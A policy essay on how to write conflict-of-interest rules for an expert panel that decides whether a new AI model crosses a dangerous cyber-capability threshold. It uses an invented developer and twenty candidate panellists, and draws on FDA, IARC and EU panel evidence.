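Panel members who have forecast AI progress have a conflict of interest when the panel's ruling determines how their forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose one member gave an 80% chance that some model would pass a threshold by the end of 2027, and another gave 20%. If the panel rules that a model has passed, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.64. If it rules that none has, the scores are reversed.

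A forecast is more specific than a general opinion about AI, and a screener can look it up. It is also evidence that the expert has thought carefully about the question. The EU form covers opinions that a candidate gave in testimony or defended while holding some position, so a forecast on a personal blog would appear only if the candidate chose to mention it under "other relevant information".

### How common the ties are

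Nobody seems to have published a count of these ties for any AI panel. The Commission has published the declarations of all 60 members of the EU panel, so someone could sort them by type of tie in a few days. That would show whether ICCL or its critics had the more accurate picture of the field.

No study has yet measured whether any of these ties changes how members of an AI panel vote. The EU panel has existed for only six months, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish individual votes on an alert. Researchers have compared the votes of FDA panel members with and without ties, but they will not be able to do the same for the EU panel unless it records votes by name and eventually releases them.

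## Writing conflict-of-interest rules for an AI threshold panel

Suppose a regulator must decide whether Alder, an invented AI company, may release its new model. It asks 11 outside experts whether the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A yes vote delays the release until Alder adds stronger safeguards. The trigger is presumptive, so the regulator must follow the majority or publish its reasons for doing otherwise. The regulator fills all 11 seats before every vote, so a recusal never counts as a vote for either side.

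### Twenty candidates and their interests

Twenty people are willing to serve. Alder has two main rivals, Birch and Cedar.

| Candidate | Relevant interest | Favours | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired cyber defence official | None | – | Votes, chairs |
| Network security professor | None | – | Votes |
| Medical statistician | None | – | Votes |
| Hospital security chief | None | – | Votes |
| Nuclear safety engineer | None | – | Votes |
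| Government computer scientist | Broad pension fund | Negligible | Votes |
| AI researcher | Forecast a 90% chance that a model would cross this threshold this year | Yes | Votes |
| AI researcher | Forecast a 10% chance of the same event | No | Votes |
| Policy researcher | Grant from a foundation that wants AI slowed | Yes | Votes |
| Policy researcher | Grant from a foundation that opposes limits on AI | No | Votes |
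| Freelance attack specialist | $15,000 a year from each of the three companies | Probably no | Votes with a waiver |
| Leader of Alder's outside safety test | Her own finding that the model is safe | No | Witness |
| Tester at a nonprofit | Needs Alder's permission to test its models | No | Witness |
| Founder of a security testing firm | Shares in the firm | Yes | Witness |
| Former Alder engineer | $20 million of Alder shares | No | Excluded |
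| Alder adviser | $60,000 a year | No | Excluded |
| Computer science professor | $400,000 of Alder computing credits | No | Excluded |
| Birch engineer on leave | $5 million of Birch shares | Unclear | Excluded |
| Former Birch consultant | $30,000 contract that ended four months ago | Unclear | Excluded |
| Security researcher | Married to an executive at Cedar, which owns 14% of Alder | Unclear | Excluded |

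The FDA's forms cover what an interest is and how large it is, but they lack the third column. Here a yes answer hurts Alder and may help people who sell safeguards, so each candidate has to state which answer would benefit her. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper published under RAND's conflict-of-interest policy, shows how to do this. Its disclosure names a security company whose researchers worked on the paper and explains which recommendations could expand the market for that company's services.

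Staff then search company websites and share registers for anything a candidate left out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known AI policy paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI companies. Staff would find ties like these in a few minutes of searching.

### Which answer a rival wants

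A delay to Alder's model could bring Birch new customers. But the panel will apply the same threshold to Birch's next model, so Birch may prefer a lenient reading. A yes helps Birch only if:

gain from Alder's delay > chance that Birch's model also crosses the threshold × cost of Birch's own delay

If Alder's delay is worth $2 billion to Birch and a delay to Birch's own model would cost it $5 billion, Birch breaks even on a yes from the panel when there is a 40% chance that the yes will delay Birch too. A rival should want a no if it has a similar model almost ready, and a yes if its models are far weaker.

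Cedar's position is harder to work out because it owns part of Alder. Real AI companies have such stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, which sells its own models, held about 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, and that Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic. With a 14% stake, Cedar would lose $1.4 billion if a delay cut Alder's value by $10 billion, so it would benefit overall only if it gained more than that in new business.

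Kanter's 2026 finding that FDA panel members with ties to competitors voted no differently from members without ties applies poorly to an AI threshold panel. Competing drug companies sometimes share an interest, as the makers of the three painkillers did in 2005, but an AI threshold applies to every developer that reaches it. Some members could also have leaned in each direction, with the effects cancelling out in the average. The AI panel's rules treat a tie to any of the three other developers the same as a tie to Alder. This is a judgment about incentives, since nobody has measured how members with such ties vote.

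### Whom to exclude

The regulator excludes anyone who depends mainly on one developer. In Pham-Kanter's 2014 study, FDA advisory committee members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, and those who served on the sponsor's advisory boards had 4.97 times the odds. These results apply fairly directly to Alder's adviser, whose relationship with the company is much like a medical consultant's.

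Studies of FDA panel votes are a poor guide to the former engineer, because the FDA kept people with large shareholdings off its panels before anyone could study their votes. Among members with waivers whom the FDA examined in 2007, the median conflict was worth $14,500. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees' holdings averaged about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*), about 3,000 times as much. The shares went on sale at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), a rise that would add about $7.5 million to a $44 million holding.

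The engineer can't solve the problem by selling the shares. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from its founders, could sell 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings. On the same terms, someone with $20 million of Alder shares would still have $11 million after both sales.

The leader of Alder's safety test also loses her vote, in her case because the panel will be judging her work. There is a medical precedent in *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*. Members could not vote on the recommendations if they had written a paper used as evidence or had ties to a product's maker or its competitors.

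### One waiver, with its reasons

Drug regulators in different countries would treat the freelance attack specialist differently. Her three contracts total $45,000, so she would have been within the $50,000 limit in the FDA's withdrawn 2008 procedure. Japan's drug council would let her attend but not vote. *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal* reports that a council member who receives ¥500,000 (about $4,400) from a single company loses her vote, and one who receives ¥5 million loses her seat.

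The case for a waiver rests on how quickly knowledge goes out of date in AI. A cardiologist who stopped consulting three years ago still understands heart disease, but a security expert who last worked with AI models three years ago has never used anything like Alder's. The regulator's published notice could read:

> She has tested all three companies' models against real networks. Staff found two other people with this experience, and both work for Alder. She earns the same amount from each company and will take no additional work from any of them until a year after the vote.

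Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.16 for members with several clients is too imprecise to show that the specialist will be impartial. The main reason for the waiver is therefore that the panel needs her knowledge, and the waiver should expire after this vote. If five more people acquire the same experience by next year, the regulator will have no reason to renew it.

The FDA posts waivers 15 days before a meeting. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which convenes experts to judge whether substances cause cancer, publishes every participant's name and interests about two months ahead, partly so that people can report conflicts it has missed (IARC *Preamble*, 2019). Two months is a long time to delay a model that may prove safe. A standing panel can instead publish members' interests when they join and any waivers 15 days before the vote.

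### Balancing strong opinions

Many AI experts have taken public positions on how dangerous the technology is. The regulator could fill this panel with people from one camp without appointing anyone with a financial tie. In an interview published by Harvard (2025), a researcher complained that the FDA's recent ad hoc panels had "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on topics the government favored.

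The two forecasters stay because they disagree with each other, and the two researchers with foundation grants stay for the same reason. Before appointing them, the regulator asks each one which test result would change their mind. Anyone who can't name one should be a witness rather than a panel member.

Staff also need to check what the foundations own. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor may want AI slowed and also own shares that would fall if a regulator slowed it. If the foundation that wants AI slowed owned part of Alder, its grantee would be a weaker counterweight to the other grantee.

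Three of the 11 voting members have financial ties, and the chair has none. A Japanese committee on skin ulcers used a similar but looser rule. *Wound, pressure ulcer, and burn guidelines (2023)* allowed people with mid-level conflicts to make up to half of the drafting committee but required the chair to be in a lower conflict category. No study shows that half, or three in 11, is the right limit. On an evenly divided panel, three members who each lean 10 percentage points the same way change the result about 7% of the time, so a limit of three keeps the effect small even if the balancing fails.

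### Witnesses, discussion and ballots

IARC uses the role of "Invited Specialist" for people whose knowledge it needs but whose conflicts of interest rule them out as judges. They join the discussion but take no part in the evaluation, and they may not draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data. Alder's panel uses the same idea for three witnesses. The leader of the safety test can explain what she did, the nonprofit's tester can say what she would have done differently, and the founder of the testing firm can describe attacks that neither of them tried. Two of the witnesses have reasons to favour a no and one has reasons to favour a yes. That is a better balance than at the FDA's public hearings, where 82% of speakers supported approval.

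Because persuasion can do as much damage as a biased vote, the witnesses leave before the panel deliberates, which IARC does not require.

Confidential evidence gives the witnesses more influence than they would have at the FDA, where panel members receive briefing papers from both the company and the agency. If only the leader of the safety test has read the full record of what the model did, the panel has to trust her summary. Every voting member therefore gets the same access to the record that she had, under a confidentiality agreement. If Alder refuses, the regulator tells the panel which records are missing, and members may take that into account.

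The meeting then has four steps:

1. Each member privately writes down the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.
2. The panel discusses the evidence. Members without ties speak first, in an order drawn by lot, and the three with ties speak last.
3. Everyone writes a second probability, a vote and a short explanation.
4. The chair reveals all the ballots together.

The evidence for simultaneous ballots comes from drug panels, but it concerns how people behave in groups, so it should carry over well to an AI panel. Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of FDA panel members were willing to vote against their own assessment after hearing earlier votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after members began voting at the same time. Newham and Midjord's result matters more here, because members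 new to a fast-moving subject have more reason to copy a colleague who seems to know it.

The regulator publishes each member's vote, explanation and interests together. It removes confidential technical details, as the EU's panel does when it publishes opinions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A secret ballot would make it harder for a company to reward a helpful member, but it would also stop anyone from checking whether members' votes correlate with their ties to companies. The panel therefore votes openly and deals with rewards separately.

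### Restricting payments after the vote

Before joining, members agree not to accept a job, shares, consulting work or a personal research grant from any AI developer for one year after their last vote. The specialist with the waiver may continue her existing contracts on the same terms. Members may also use computing credits that a company offers to all researchers on equal terms, since the rule could otherwise stop their research.

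IARC has a similar rule, which expects its experts to avoid related consulting, and any use of inside information for gain, until it publishes the full volume. The FDA has no such rule. In Science's 2018 investigation, 40 of the 107 advisers later received more than $10,000. David Kessler, a former FDA head, told Science that a ban on future payments would have "a lot of thorny aspects" but was worth discussing.

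The investigation also suggests that many experts could accept a ban. Of the 107 advisers and the 11 government scientists who served with them, 47 (about 40%) took less than $800 from drug companies after their service, so a ban would have cost them almost nothing.

The argument for restricting later payments is stronger for AI panels than for drug panels, even though nobody has shown that such payments changed any FDA votes. Far fewer companies build the most advanced models than make drugs, and a job at one of them can come with shares worth millions. The ban covers every developer because members who have read Alder's confidential test records would be valuable to Birch.

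The cost is higher too. If a member could earn $800,000 a year at Cedar and earns $200,000 at her university, a one-year ban costs her $600,000. Some of the best young researchers will refuse to serve. The regulator could shorten the ban to six months for companies other than Alder, or pay members more, though it could hardly match that sum. A longer ban would deter more people. Because a company can wait out any ban, members also report their income from AI developers for two more years, and the regulator publishes it.

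### Why the panel's own record won't show whether the rules work

The panel will vote too rarely for its votes to show whether members' ties matter, so the votes can't guide later revisions to these rules.

Suppose it answers ten questions a year, which gives 30 votes by tied members and 80 by the others. Suppose also that tied members give the answer that suits their interests 60% of the time, and untied members give that same answer 50% of the time. This is roughly the difference Pham-Kanter found for exclusive ties. The number of tied votes needed to detect it is:

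n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) / k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.5, and k is the number of untied votes for each tied vote, 8/3. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.094) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 262

At 30 tied votes a year, that takes nearly nine years. The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of votes needed:

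| Tied members give the answer that suits them | Tied votes needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 1,070 | 36 |
| 60% | 262 | 8.7 |
| 65% | 112 | 3.7 |
| 83% | 17 | 0.6 |

The last row matches Pham-Kanter's figure for advisory boards. The regulator could therefore detect an extreme bias from the panel's record within a year, but only if it had appointed people with the kind of tie that produces that bias.

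Nine years is optimistic. A unanimous vote can't reveal differences between members, and if 26% of questions get one, as on FDA panels since the voting reform, the wait grows to nearly 12 years. Members also tend to vote in consistent ways. If each serves for two years and casts 20 votes, and any two votes by the same member have a correlation of just 0.05, the panel needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many votes. That alone would extend the wait from nearly nine years to 17. By then the models, the companies and probably the threshold will have changed, so the result wouldn't describe the panel in place.

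### What to measure instead

Several panels could combine their records. Five panels of this size would collect 262 votes by members with ties in 21 months, if the votes were independent. The panels would have to define ties the same way, publish votes by name, and compare members only with colleagues who answered the same question.

The probabilities on the ballots are more informative than the votes. A yes could come from someone who is 51% sure or 99% sure, and the vote alone hides the difference. Suppose a member's probabilities vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, and she votes yes whenever she is above 50%. A bias of only 5 points then raises her rate of yes votes from 50% to 60%. If members' answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 97 tied forecasts to detect that bias:

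n = 7.84 × 0.15² × (1 + 3/8) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 97

That is just over three years for one panel, or about eight months for five.

A difference in forecasts could still mean that members with conflicts of interest know more. To find out, the regulator needs to ask questions whose answers will later become known. "Is this model dangerous?" may never be answered, especially if a yes vote keeps the model off the market. The FDA has the same problem with drugs it rejects. A better question is "Will the government's test team, given three more months, get the model to complete all ten stages of the attack?" The team runs the test whatever the panel decides, and the regulator then gives each member's forecast a Brier score.

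If tied members gave such events an average probability of 35%, untied members gave 45%, and the events happened 36% of the time, the tied members would look better informed. But with ten answers a year, chance could easily move that 36% by 15 points in either direction. Reducing this margin to 5 points would take about 90 answers. The regulator could collect them sooner by asking for several forecasts at every meeting, although it would learn less from ten questions about one model than from ten questions about ten models.

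### No ties at all, or disclosure only

Supporters of a stricter rule would also remove the two grant holders and the attack specialist. ICCL quotes David Michaels, a former US workplace safety chief, who said that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The legal risk that ICCL raised applies here too. Alder's lawyers would notice that one voter's funder wants AI slowed, and a judge might not accept that the other voter's opposing grant balances this. A rule without exceptions also means officials don't have to decide whose knowledge is indispensable, a decision they could manipulate to get the panel they want.

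The regulator would then have to find three new members outside the pool, since all nine of the other candidates have ties. It could probably find willing people, since hundreds applied for the 60 seats on the EU's panel, according to Tech Policy Press, but they might know less than the members they replace. If the eight remaining members are each right 70% of the time and the three who leave were each right 80% of the time, the original panel reaches the wrong answer in about 5% of cases. That rises to 8% if the replacements are right 70% of the time, and to 11% if they are right 60% of the time. These figures assume that the three departing members were unbiased, so they show the most accuracy the panel would lose under the strict rule, given these rates.

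Under the loosest rule, the regulator would choose the people who know most about Alder's model and publish their interests. Jonathan Halperin, one of the FDA advisers in Science's investigation, said, "The key is disclosure, not squeaky cleanness." His argument is stronger in AI than in medicine. Any cardiologist can read the published trials of a heart drug, but hardly anyone without a connection to Alder has seen its unreleased model in use. The regulator also makes the final decision and can discount a vote that looks biased.

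For this panel, five of the people with that knowledge have ties only to Alder: the engineer, the adviser, the professor, the leader of the safety test and the nonprofit's tester. If all five had seats and each leaned towards Alder by 15 percentage points, as FDA members with sponsor ties did in Kanter's 2026 results, an otherwise evenly divided panel would clear the model 68% of the time instead of 50%. The coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues (2005) suggests that publishing their interests would not reliably correct this. Ignoring the vote would also be awkward for the regulator, because under the presumptive trigger it would have to say publicly that it distrusts the experts it chose.

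If the regulator can't manage the full set of rules, the strict rule is the safer choice for this panel. Excluded experts can't vote, but they can still testify, so the panel can hear much of what they know. If experts with conflicts only have to disclose them, the panel has no comparable way to remove their bias after they vote. The choice would be closer if the panel's vote were purely advisory and the regulator had enough skilled staff to test the model itself.
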